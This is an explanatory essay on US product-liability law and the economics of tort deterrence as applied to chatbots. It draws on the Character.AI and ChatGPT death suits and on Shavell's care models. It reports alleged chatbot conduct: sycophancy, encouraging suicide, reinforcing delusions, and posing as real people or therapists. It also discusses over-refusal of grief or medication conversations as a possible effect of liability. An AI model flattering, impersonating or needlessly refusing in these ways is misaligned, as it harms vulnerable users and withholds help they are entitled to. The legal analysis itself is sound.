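# Can tort liability for design defects make AI models behave more safely?

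## Design-defect law and the parts of a chatbot it judges

Product liability is the law on when a product's maker or seller must pay for an injury the product causes. It is part of tort law, which covers civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue for money or a court order. American courts developed it in disputes over physical goods such as cars and power tools. Since October 2024, they have also had to consider claims against chatbot developers, whose software allegedly encouraged users to kill themselves, reinforced their delusions or helped them plan violence.

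The first of the death suits was against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions. Suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in 2025. In February 2026 a San Francisco Superior Court judge agreed to join twelve of them into one proceeding, JCCP 5431 (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). This group, the coordinated ChatGPT cases, is still growing. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted thirteen new complaints against the company in two days of October, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs.

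The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving parents and the public about how safe its products were. A company can address that charge by changing what it tells people. The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases argue that ChatGPT itself was badly designed, and that only a different design would have been acceptable. If tort law can make models behave more safely, design-defect claims are the most likely way.

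### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the plaintiff has to prove a duty, a breach of that duty, a legally recognised injury, and causation. Proving causation means showing that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is close enough to justify liability. The second requirement usually depends on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable defendant could have anticipated that kind of harm.

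Strict liability does not depend on how careful the defendant was. The plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold a product that was already defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused an injury. A developer that spent a year testing its model with a large safety team might therefore win a negligence case and still lose a strict liability case over the same death. One common justification for this rule is that a business can absorb or insure against the loss more easily than the injured person can.

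Plaintiffs usually plead both negligence and strict liability. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint Edelson PC filed in San Francisco, includes counts of negligence, strict liability for a design defect, strict liability for failure to warn, and negligent failure to warn. Pleading both is useful because strict liability applies to products, and OpenAI may persuade a court that a chatbot is a service. Negligence also covers services, so that claim could survive.

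The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) recounts how strict liability for products spread from the 1960s and made it much easier for injured people to recover money. From the 1980s, many state legislatures cut it back. Consumer advocates have always defended it partly as an incentive to make safer goods. Whether it would make software safer is a question of economics as much as law.

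### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

Most design-defect law is state law, which judges built up case by case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of it called Restatements. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it, but two of them have shaped nearly every American product case.

The older is §402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965, which most states adopted. It makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm from "any product in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer", even if the seller took every possible care. The full text, reproduced in CALI's open-textbook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, contains no separate test for a bad design. This may be because the drafters were thinking of manufacturing defects, as the legal scholar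 George Priest argued in 1989. He argued that courts later stretched the rule to cover design and warnings. Pushaw defends that reading against Priest's critics.

The Restatement (Third) of 1998 distinguishes three kinds of product defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, like a truck that leaves the factory with a cracked bolt. It has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence makes the product not reasonably safe. A design defect is in the plan itself, so every unit has it. Under §2(b), a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm and its omission makes the product not reasonably safe.

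The words "foreseeable" and "reasonable" reintroduce much of what strict liability was supposed to remove. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that a design-defect inquiry can resemble a negligence inquiry, because a court that compares the product with available alternatives is in effect asking how careful the maker was. Some courts have resisted this approach. The American Law Institute meant its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* to supersede §402A, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court declined to adopt it (opinion on the Pennsylvania Courts website). What a plaintiff must prove about a chatbot's design therefore depends on the state.

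### Why a harmful answer is a design claim

The Texas Supreme Court distinguished manufacturing defects from design defects in *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007). Tiburicio Ledesma's nearly new pickup had lost its rear axle assembly in a crash, and the two sides disagreed about whether the part failed before the impact or because of it. The court held that to find a manufacturing defect, a jury had to find that the truck deviated from Ford's specifications or planned output, not just that it was dangerous. Without that requirement, a jury might hold Ford liable for the truck's design without the proof of a safer alternative that Texas requires for design claims.

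All users of a given version of ChatGPT draw on the same trained model, and when it gives a dangerous answer, the process behind that answer ran as the engineers built it to run. The answer therefore doesn't normally involve a manufacturing defect, which is a flaw that makes one copy of a product depart from its intended design.

Some plaintiffs plead a manufacturing defect anyway. The National Law Review describes one such suit, *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, over sexualised images that a chatbot made from a woman's photographs. The argument has some basis, because a model's output is partly random and developers publish rules for how they want their models to behave. A plaintiff could therefore say that a harmful output departs from the developer's own plan, and would then not have to prove that a safer design was possible. But the *Ledesma* court also refused to treat a malfunction by itself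 as proof of a defect. And if a model gives a dangerous answer once in every thousand similar conversations, every copy has the same failure rate, so the rate looks like a property of the design.

Failure-to-warn claims are easier to apply to chatbots than design-defect claims, but they do less to change the model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first lawsuit over a death linked to Character.AI, a mother alleged that she would have kept her 14-year-old son off the app had she known its dangers (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). A developer could address such a claim by adding a prominent notice to parents, without changing the model.

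### What "design" means in a chatbot

ELIZA (1966), one of the earliest chatbots, picked scripted replies by matching keywords, so a bad reply could easily be traced to a line somebody had written. Nobody writes a modern chatbot's replies. Its developer first trains a large language model on huge quantities of text to predict the next word, then uses post-training to shape how the model answers and what it refuses. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) describes one common post-training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for responses that people prefer.

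People often prefer to hear that they are right, which leads to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. The petition behind the coordinated ChatGPT cases lists "heightened sycophancy" among the design choices that allegedly fostered dependency, along with human-like mannerisms, round-the-clock availability, a push toward long conversations, and a memory that stores intimate details. In another case, over a mass shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT lacked an adequate way to pass a dangerous conversation to a human being.

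These allegations concern two kinds of design features. Some features change what the model generates in reply to a user. Others operate outside the model, controlling who can use it and for how long, or intervening in a conversation.

| Component | What the developer decides | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which text the model learns from | Model's own behaviour |
| Post-training | Which answers earn a reward and which requests the model refuses | Model's own behaviour |
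| System prompt | The standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message | Model's own behaviour, without retraining |
| Memory | Which details of earlier chats the model receives again | Model's own behaviour, without retraining |
| Human-like persona | Name, tone, professions of feeling | Mostly the model's own behaviour, partly the app's voice and appearance |
| Output classifiers | Which replies a separate program blocks or flags | Surrounds the model |
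| Session limits | When the app suggests or forces a break | Surrounds the model |
| Age checks | Who may use the chatbot, or which version they get | Surrounds the model |
| Crisis hand-off | When the app shows a hotline number or alerts a person | Surrounds the model |

Some safety features can fall into either group, depending on how the developer builds them. A developer can train a model to bring up a crisis line, or have a separate program display the number without changing the model's replies. An age check can block teenagers or switch them to a model with different training. A change belongs to the first group if the model would now answer the same conversation differently. Alignment research, which tries to make models reliably do what people intend, is mostly about that group.

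Lawyers have their own reasons to target the product around the model. If a plaintiff attacks the words of an answer, the developer will reply that the suit punishes speech. The law firm K&L Gates observes in *AI Product Liability* (2026) that plaintiffs therefore increasingly draft their complaints around guardrails, default settings, escalation pathways and marketing, so that the case looks like a dispute about a product. Bills in Congress also favor measures that don't require a better-behaved model, such as age verification, break reminders, links to crisis services and notices that the chatbot is not human. Sycophancy claims are the important exception, since a developer can't do much about flattery without changing how the model responds.

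### What each stage of a lawsuit settles

A complaint shows only what the plaintiff alleges. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, called a demurrer in California's state courts, which asks the court to end the case early because the allegations, even if true, do not support a legal claim. OpenAI made such a request in the Florida State case in September 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

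If the judge agrees with the defendant at this point, the plaintiff may never see an internal document. Henson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* that suits over the harms of algorithms used to end here because courts applied Section 230, the 1996 statute that bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. That history explains the attention to *Garcia*, in which Judge Anne Conway let the design and warning claims go ahead in May 2025.

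But surviving a motion to dismiss does not prove a defect. Lawyers disagree about how much *Garcia* decided. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, read it as rejecting the argument that AI software falls outside product law altogether. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, whether the chatbot was a product remained open. Both readings are defensible. Conway treated the app as a product only to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, and she had to assume the mother's account of those defects was true.

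Procedural rulings do not decide the merits of a case. When Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a federal wrongful death suit in favour of the San Francisco proceeding, he decided only that the federal case need not wait (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). Emergency orders can have an immediate effect. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge required OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order applied only to that account and did not require any change to the model.

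Discovery comes next, though it can begin earlier. Each side must hand over documents and make witnesses available for sworn questioning. Discovery doesn't decide claims, but it can still hurt a company. Ulmer and colleagues point out that a company may have to disclose its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments even if it eventually wins on the law.

Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a decision without trial because no material fact is in genuine dispute. A developer that wins has shown that the plaintiff's evidence could not support a verdict for the plaintiff. If the developer loses, the case goes to a jury, but the court has not found the design defective. Design cases often reach a jury because whether a product is defective is ordinarily a question of fact.

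At trial, the plaintiff compares what the company shipped with what it could have shipped, using internal emails and the results of product experiments. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes this pattern. A verdict for the plaintiff establishes that the product was defective and caused the plaintiff's injury, based on the evidence in that case. It does not bind the next jury, which may disagree about the same model.

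Appeal courts mostly review questions of law, and their rulings bind the courts below them. They can also overturn a jury's verdict. Ledesma won 11 to 1 before a jury, with $215,380 in damages, and won again in the court of appeals. The Texas Supreme Court then ordered a new trial because the trial judge had given the jury the wrong definition of a manufacturing defect.

Most of this may never happen in a given case, since the parties can settle at any time. *Garcia* settled in January 2026 on largely undisclosed terms, before anyone ruled on whether the chatbot was in fact defective. A settlement creates no precedent and no finding of fault, but it can still cost the developer money. A developer that fears a verdict may also change its product before a case gets that far.

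The coordinated ChatGPT cases are a long way from a verdict. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December the families still did not know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible at all, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

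### The chain from lawsuit to safer model

For a design-defect suit to change how a developer's models behave, each of these links has to hold, or the developer has to believe that it probably will:

1. The court accepts that the chatbot, or the feature at issue, is a product, or lets the plaintiff continue in negligence.
2. The plaintiff shows that the design was defective, which in many states means identifying a safer design that the developer could have used.
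3. A reasonable developer could have foreseen that kind of harm.
4. The defect caused the injury, even though the user, or someone else, also made choices along the way.
5. Neither Section 230 nor the constitutional protection of speech blocks the claim.
6. The developer itself bears enough of the cost that a safer design looks cheaper than further lawsuits.
7. The developer spends the money on how the model behaves, and not only on the warnings, age checks and hotline links around it.

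## How liability is meant to change spending on safety

The last two links in that chain concern money. Economists expect a developer that has to pay for the injuries its chatbot causes to spend on safety as long as preventing those injuries costs less than paying for them. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of the standard theory.

### The care model

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes x for the amount that an injurer spends on care. For a chatbot developer, x would include the safety team's salaries, the computing time for extra post-training, and any revenue it loses because users find a more cautious chatbot less appealing. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If an accident causes a loss of L, the expected harm is p(x)L and the total cost to society is:

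x + p(x)L

The efficient level of care, x*, minimizes the sum of the cost of care and the expected harm. Some risk normally remains at x*, because beyond that point another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for its own care and also pays L whenever an accident happens. Its expected cost is the same sum, so a developer that minimises its own costs will choose x*. The court has to measure only the harm and doesn't need to know x*.

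Under negligence, the court sets a standard of due care, and a developer that meets it pays nothing even if someone gets hurt. Suppose the court sets the standard at x*. Spending more would be a waste, since the developer already escapes liability. Spending less would make it liable for the harm, and its total cost would be at least x* + p(x*)L, which is more than the x* needed to comply. Both rules therefore lead to the same level of care, a result that Shavell credits to a 1973 paper by Brown.

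The negligence result depends on the court finding the right standard. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for doing so in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge, the *Anna C*, had broken loose in New York Harbor and struck a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. The barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous day, so nobody noticed the leak in time for nearby tugs to keep the barge afloat. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of a breakaway (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

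B < PL

The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. Hand never put numbers into the formula. To match Shavell's x*, a court has to apply the formula to one precaution at a time, with B as the cost of the next precaution and PL as the expected harm it would prevent.

In this example, which uses hypothetical figures, a developer can choose among three levels of safety work before releasing a chatbot.

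| Safety spending | Expected harm that remains | Total cost to society | Developer's cost if it pays for 10% of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0m | $40m | $40m | $4m |
| $5m | $15m | $20m | $6.5m |
| $20m | $8m | $28m | $20.8m |

The middle level, $5m, has the lowest total cost, and Hand's formula gives the same answer. A developer that spends nothing is negligent, because spending $5m would prevent $25m of harm. Once it spends $5m it is no longer negligent, since raising that to $20m would cost another $15m and prevent only $7m more harm.

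### Where strict liability and negligence differ

At the middle level, $15m of expected harm remains. The developer pays for it under strict liability, while the victims bear it under negligence. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) introduced the distinction between how carefully someone does an activity and how much of it they do. For a company, how much it does means how much of the product it sells. Strict liability adds the cost of the remaining harm to the product's price, so people buy less of a risky product. Under negligence, the price covers only production and care, so the company sells too much.

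Suppose the chatbot in the example is worth $12m in total, before safety costs, and the developer captures all of it. Under negligence, the developer spends $5m on safety, launches the product and makes $7m. But society loses $8m, because the safety work and the remaining harm together cost $20m. Under strict liability, the developer would bear that loss, so it would hold the product back or find a safer group of users.

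Design-defect law may not provide this restraint, even when it is called strict liability. If the plaintiff must prove a reasonable alternative design, a developer that already uses the best reasonable design owes nothing for the remaining harm, just as under negligence. American courts also impose strict liability on certain dangerous activities, whether or not a product is involved, but they generally require the activity to be uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against that requirement. While the requirement stands, this form of strict liability fits chatbots poorly because they are so widely used.

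Another difference between negligence and strict liability matters more for alignment. Under negligence, a court can't include in its standard of care something that it can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A jury can easily see whether an app checked users' ages or displayed a hotline number, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether the developer gave too much weight to users' approval during post-training. In theory, then, negligence will produce too little of the care that courts find hard to judge. Under full strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was, so it has a reason to look for the cheapest way of reducing that harm, including ways no judge would have thought of.

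Liability might be unnecessary if customers knew the risks. Shavell shows that when buyers can see how dangerous each company's product is, they will pay less for the dangerous ones, so companies will choose x* without the threat of a lawsuit. If buyers know only the average risk, a careful company can't charge more than a careless one, so without liability no company spends anything on care. Chatbot users seem closer to the second situation, since they have no practical way to compare how often rival models encourage delusions. Even perfectly informed customers would have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, such as the people shot at Florida State University.

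### When the developer pays for only part of the harm

The example so far assumes that the developer pays for all the harm it is liable for. If it pays for only a share of that harm, q (the payment rate), its expected cost under strict liability becomes x + q·p(x)L. The last column of the table shows this cost when q is 10%. Spending nothing costs the developer $4m, the middle level costs $6.5m, and the highest level costs $20.8m. The developer therefore spends nothing, and society bears a total cost of $40m instead of $20m.

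The middle level costs $5m and prevents $25m of harm, so it becomes the developer's best choice only when the payment rate exceeds 20%. The highest level is never the best choice for the developer, even if the developer pays for all the harm.

Negligence can give a developer reason to spend on safety at a lower payment rate than strict liability can. A developer that meets the standard of care owes nothing, so it compares $5m with its share of the full $40m, and the threshold falls to 12.5%. Shavell (1986) found in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that injurers who can't pay for all the harm they cause similarly begin to take efficient care at a lower level of wealth under negligence than under strict liability. At a payment rate of 10%, though, neither rule gives the developer in the example a financial reason to spend anything.

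Several things push the payment rate down:

- **Victims who do not sue.** A victim has no financial reason to sue if the case costs more than the harm. Shavell gives the example of a certain loss of $100 that $1 of care would almost always prevent. If suing costs $200, nobody sues and the injurer has no reason to spend the dollar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.
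- **Failed proof.** Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not the cause of the harm. Imagine that 100 of a chatbot's users would have died by suicide anyway and the chatbot causes 20 more deaths. If nobody can tell which 20, the chance that it caused any particular death is 20 in 120, or about 17%, and the developer pays nothing. Some courts have instead made defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm. Paying 17% of the loss for each of the 120 deaths would add up to the full cost of 20.
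- **Legal immunity.** Where Section 230 applies, it takes the payment rate to zero. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a different shield, which would protect developers from tort liability for their customers' misuse if a private body certifies that they meet a heightened standard of care. That standard would then have to supply the incentive that the shield removes.
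- **Insolvency.** In Shavell's 1986 paper, an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

The company that pays for a harm is sometimes not the one that developed the model. Many businesses build products on a model they rent from a developer, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that any party that could reduce the harm but bears none of the loss will tend to underinvest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes this arrangement for everyday errors, not catastrophes. It finds that the developer may invest too little in safety because its business customers keep part of the benefit. Making the developer liable gives similar results in Tsoy's analysis, since the developer can pass the cost on through its access fees.

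### Punitive damages as a multiplier

A court can offset a low payment rate by raising damages in the cases that succeed. If the developer pays for only one tenth of the harm, damages in those cases should be ten times the harm, or 1/q times in general. With no safety work, the developer in the example would then expect to pay 10% of $400m, or the full $40m, and the $5m level would again be its cheapest option.

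Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, use this reasoning to argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They would make a company pay extra for dumping toxic waste at night, but not for causing an obvious accident. Harm from a chatbot can also go unnoticed, because it often begins in a private conversation. But the developer may have a transcript, which makes the harm easier to prove once somebody asks for it.

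American law doesn't follow this principle closely. Polinsky and Shavell note that it emphasises how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is. It also limits the size of awards. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker*, the Supreme Court limited punitive damages in maritime cases to the amount of the compensatory damages, a ratio that *Punitive Damages by Numbers* criticises as lacking a sound scientific basis. That limit doesn't govern ordinary state-law claims over chatbots, but if it applied in the example, damages could at most double, which would raise the developer's effective payment rate from 10% to 20%. The developer would then expect to pay $8m in total whether it spent nothing or $5m on safety, so it would have no financial reason to prefer the safer design.

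### Costs beyond damages, and ways to avoid paying

Lawsuits also cost companies money that never reaches victims. Shavell cites estimates that for every dollar victims receive, a dollar or more goes to administering the liability system, including lawyers and the parties' time. Executives have to prepare for testimony, and discovery can expose embarrassing documents that drive customers away. If these costs came to another 15% of the harm, lawsuits would cost the developer 25% of the harm instead of 10%, and the $5m level would become its best choice.

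Liability encourages developers to spend more on safety only if a safer product reduces their legal costs. If plaintiffs' lawyers would sue the developer of a popular chatbot just as often after the chatbot became safer, those costs would be the same however much the developer spent on safety, so they wouldn't affect how much it chose to spend.

A developer can also reduce its liability costs by lowering the payment rate without reducing the harm. Suppose it expects to pay for half of the harm, so spending $5m on safety is its cheapest option, at a total cost of $12.5m. Its lawyers then suggest spending $2m on disclaimers and a compliance file, which would prevent no injuries but would cut the payment rate to 15%. The developer's total cost would be $8m with the paperwork alone and $9.25m with both the paperwork and the safety work, so it buys the paperwork and drops the safety work. Shavell's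 basic model doesn't include this option, because x covers only spending that makes accidents less likely.

### Uncertain legal standards

Developers also don't know exactly what courts will require of them. Let F(x) be the probability that a court finds a given level of care inadequate. The developer's expected cost under negligence is then x + F(x)p(x)L. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that this uncertainty can lead to either too little care or too much. In Shavell's notation, a developer at the efficient level x* saves money by cutting care slightly if:

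1 − F(x*) > |F′(x*)| p(x*)L

The left side is the chance that the developer would escape liability anyway. The last dollar of care at x* prevents a dollar of expected harm, but the developer saves only the part it would have had to pay for. That dollar also makes the developer less likely to be held liable for all the harm that remains. The right side measures this second benefit, with |F′(x*)| as the reduction in the chance of liability. If the right side is larger, the developer will take more care than is efficient.

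Developers tend to take too little care when they have little idea how much courts will require, because a little more care hardly changes their odds of being held liable. If they know roughly what courts will require, a small safety margin can greatly reduce their risk, so they tend to take too much care. A chatbot developer might then train its model to refuse any conversation about grief or medication, including conversations that would have helped the user. The law on chatbots is still so unsettled that too little care seems the more likely error for now, although a developer that expects very large damages could still take too much.

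The same analysis complicates the case for punitive damages. Calfee and Craswell found that when a negligent defendant has to pay for the full harm, multiplying damages by one over the probability of liability sets them too high, because taking more care also lowers that probability. The right multiplier is smaller and can be below one. In *Deterrence and Damages* (1999), Craswell also found that multiplying by one over the probability often fails to produce the best level of deterrence.

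A clear standard can also be set at the wrong level. Shavell shows that injurers will meet a standard that is too low but do no more. They will also meet one that is slightly too high, but if it is far too high they will ignore it and pay the damages. If juries came to regard a hotline banner as reasonable care, the theory predicts that developers would add the banner without changing the model's behaviour.

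### Racing a competitor to release

Safety work takes time, and a developer that delays a release may lose customers to a rival. Suppose a developer that spends $5m on safety would lose $25m in sales because its rival releases immediately. Under strict liability, its total cost would be $45m, made up of the safety work, the lost sales and $15m for the remaining harm. Doing no safety work would cost it $40m, so it skips the work even though it must pay for all the harm it causes. Most of the $25m isn't a loss to society, because the rival makes those sales.

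The developer has an incentive to skip the safety work even if its rival is careful. Releasing first would take $25m in sales from the rival and reduce the developer's net cost to $15m, while being careful would cost it $20m. So both companies skip the work, although both would be better off if neither did.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar problem with much higher stakes. Three labs race through the period when AI takes over AI research, and a catastrophe at any of them would ruin them all. With illustrative figures, the race takes 18 months, but it would take 69 under a rule that set the same pace for every lab. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals only partly match it. Falling behind may also make people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind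 were more likely to choose the unsafe option, although a stylised game is weak evidence about what a company's board would do.

Unlike a voluntary pledge, liability can apply to every competitor that a court can reach. In the example, a correctly set negligence standard would stop the race if negligent developers paid for all the harm. A developer that met the standard while its rival raced ahead would spend $5m and lose $25m in sales, but it would owe nothing for the remaining harm. Its $30m total would still be less than the $40m it would owe for skipping the work. But the race leaves much less margin for error. Without a race, the developer would do the safety work if it expected to pay for more than 12.5% of the harm, but with a rival racing ahead, that threshold rises to 75%.

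## Whether a chatbot is a product, a service or speech

Strict liability applies to products, but not to services, such as a doctor's advice, and usually not to ideas, even when they are sold in a book. A chatbot has something in common with all three. A developer can therefore argue that product law doesn't apply, or that the Constitution protects what the chatbot writes.

The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. Intangible things, such as electricity, can also qualify if people buy and use them much as they do physical goods. Services do not qualify. Strict liability grew out of mass production. Customers usually had no contract with the factory, which once prevented them from suing it, and they had little hope of proving what had gone wrong inside. By contrast, an architect deals directly with the client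 and tailors the work to the job, so courts ask only whether the architect was careless.

### The mushroom guide and the navigation chart

The best-known case on whether ideas are products is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). The plaintiffs fell ill after eating wild mushrooms they had picked using a published guide. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected their product liability claim. The court said that the paper and print of a book, such as a volume of Shakespeare's sonnets, may be a product, but the ideas and expression in it are not. It added that other areas of law deal with harmful ideas, such as libel, misrepresentation and negligence.

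An earlier California decision, *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1985), seemed to support the opposite result. It applied strict liability to a navigation chart that left out the highest ground near an airport, and a chart is also information on paper. The Ninth Circuit responded that a chart is a tool, like a compass, whereas the mushroom guide was like a book about how to use a compass. The court added that software that fails to do what it was meant to do might also count as a tool, but the case didn't involve software, so that remark isn't binding.

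A chatbot could fall on either side of this line. Someone who asks it which mushrooms are safe to eat wants information, as the readers of the guide did. But no author wrote the answer, and the user gets it by operating software.

*Hardin v. PDX* (2014) comes closer to the chatbot problem. A woman went blind after taking a drug. Her pharmacy's software had shortened the drug's leaflet, leaving out the manufacturer's most serious warning. The software company argued that information is not a product. The plaintiffs replied that the defective product was the program, not the information it produced. A California appeals court let the claim continue, but only because the company had not yet shown that this theory was wrong.

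According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), American courts have typically viewed software as a service, which makes strict liability uncertain. European Union legislation, by contrast, counts software as a product.

### The split over social media

Hundreds of young people and their families have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, alleging that the companies designed their platforms to addict children. Many of these suits ended up in two large groups in California, one in state court and one in federal court. In late 2023 the two courts differed on whether to treat the platforms as products.

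The state judge held that the platforms were not products. They were not tangible, and they were not much like electricity because the companies' algorithms gave each user a different experience. The judge also doubted that a jury could apply the usual tests of a defective design, which depend on knowing what the product is for. The purpose of a lawnmower is obvious, but a grandmother may use a social media site to see pictures of her grandchildren while a business uses it to find customers. Finally, the judge thought the families' real complaint was about a deliberate course of conduct, which negligence was better suited to assess. The general negligence claim therefore went ahead, but the strict liability claims failed, as did the negligence claims that the families had framed in terms of product law.

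The federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, objected that both sides were treating the question as "all or nothing". Her ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, separately considers alleged defects such as endless feeds, late-night notifications, photo filters, weak age checks and accounts that are hard to delete. She declined to treat a whole platform as a product and asked whether each challenged function was one, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A plaintiff can therefore keep a claim about the age checks even after losing one about the feed.

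The state judge's reasoning fits ChatGPT fairly well. People use it for homework, coding and companionship, and it tailors every reply to the user. The plaintiffs can answer that everyone gets the same underlying model, but a similar argument about a shared algorithm did not help the social media plaintiffs.

Other California trial judges have also disagreed. In March 2023 one dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta because Facebook was "more akin to a service than a product". In a tentative ruling in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), the judge thought it enough for now that the plaintiffs had alleged that the Uber app was a product, and left the question of proof for later. The judge also noted that written decisions of California trial courts have no value as precedent, so none of these rulings binds the judge in the ChatGPT cases.

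### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer had recently turned 14 when he started using Character.AI in 2023, and his mental state soon got much worse, according to the complaint described in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. He allegedly fell in love with a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reported that, according to the complaint, he had told the chatbot moments earlier that he would "come home right now".

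That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had built the underlying model. She alleged that Character Technologies had programmed its chatbots to present themselves as real people, licensed psychotherapists and adult lovers.

Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in the Middle District of Florida ruled on the motion to dismiss on 21 May 2025. She accepted that courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products. But Garcia had also complained about features of the app, such as its failure to check users' ages and its lack of a way to report problems. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions within the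 app".

Most of the other claims survived too. On negligence, Conway found that the defendants owed a duty of care because they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control it. She dismissed a claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, because she did not consider their conduct outrageous enough.

Google remained in the case as the alleged maker of a component, the language model inside the app. Eric Goldman, an internet law professor, worried in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) that any company supplying a model for someone else's product could now face strict liability for the harm that product does, though he admitted he was not a products liability expert. If he is right, the ruling matters a good deal for alignment, because the company that trains a model can often change its behaviour more thoroughly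 than a company that rents it.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", and wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech".

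Her qualification left the company free to make the argument again with evidence. Much of the rest of the ruling was also provisional. Conway inferred that Google knew the app was defective partly from its alleged decision in 2021 not to release an earlier version. Goldman points out that Conway could not yet consider whether Google or Character.AI had since fixed the problem. She also had not decided whether age checks or a reporting tool would have saved Sewell's life.

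A defendant in federal court usually can't appeal this kind of ruling until the case is over. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal early, with support from FIRE, a free speech group. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that an appeals court should consider the question quickly because early decisions about a new medium can become the default for decades. Judge Conway refused permission in July 2025, and the parties settled six months later. The most important American ruling on chatbot liability is therefore a preliminary decision by one trial judge, and other judges don't have to follow it.

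### The case for protecting what chatbots write

Character Technologies argued, in a motion quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product liability claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide.

In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit that blamed a suicide on a song's lyrics. The plaintiffs needed to show that the music was intended and likely to cause an imminent suicide. In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981), the victim of an assault that imitated a scene in a television film also lost. The Supreme Court extended full First Amendment protection to video games in 2011, when it struck down a California law restricting the sale of violent games to minors.

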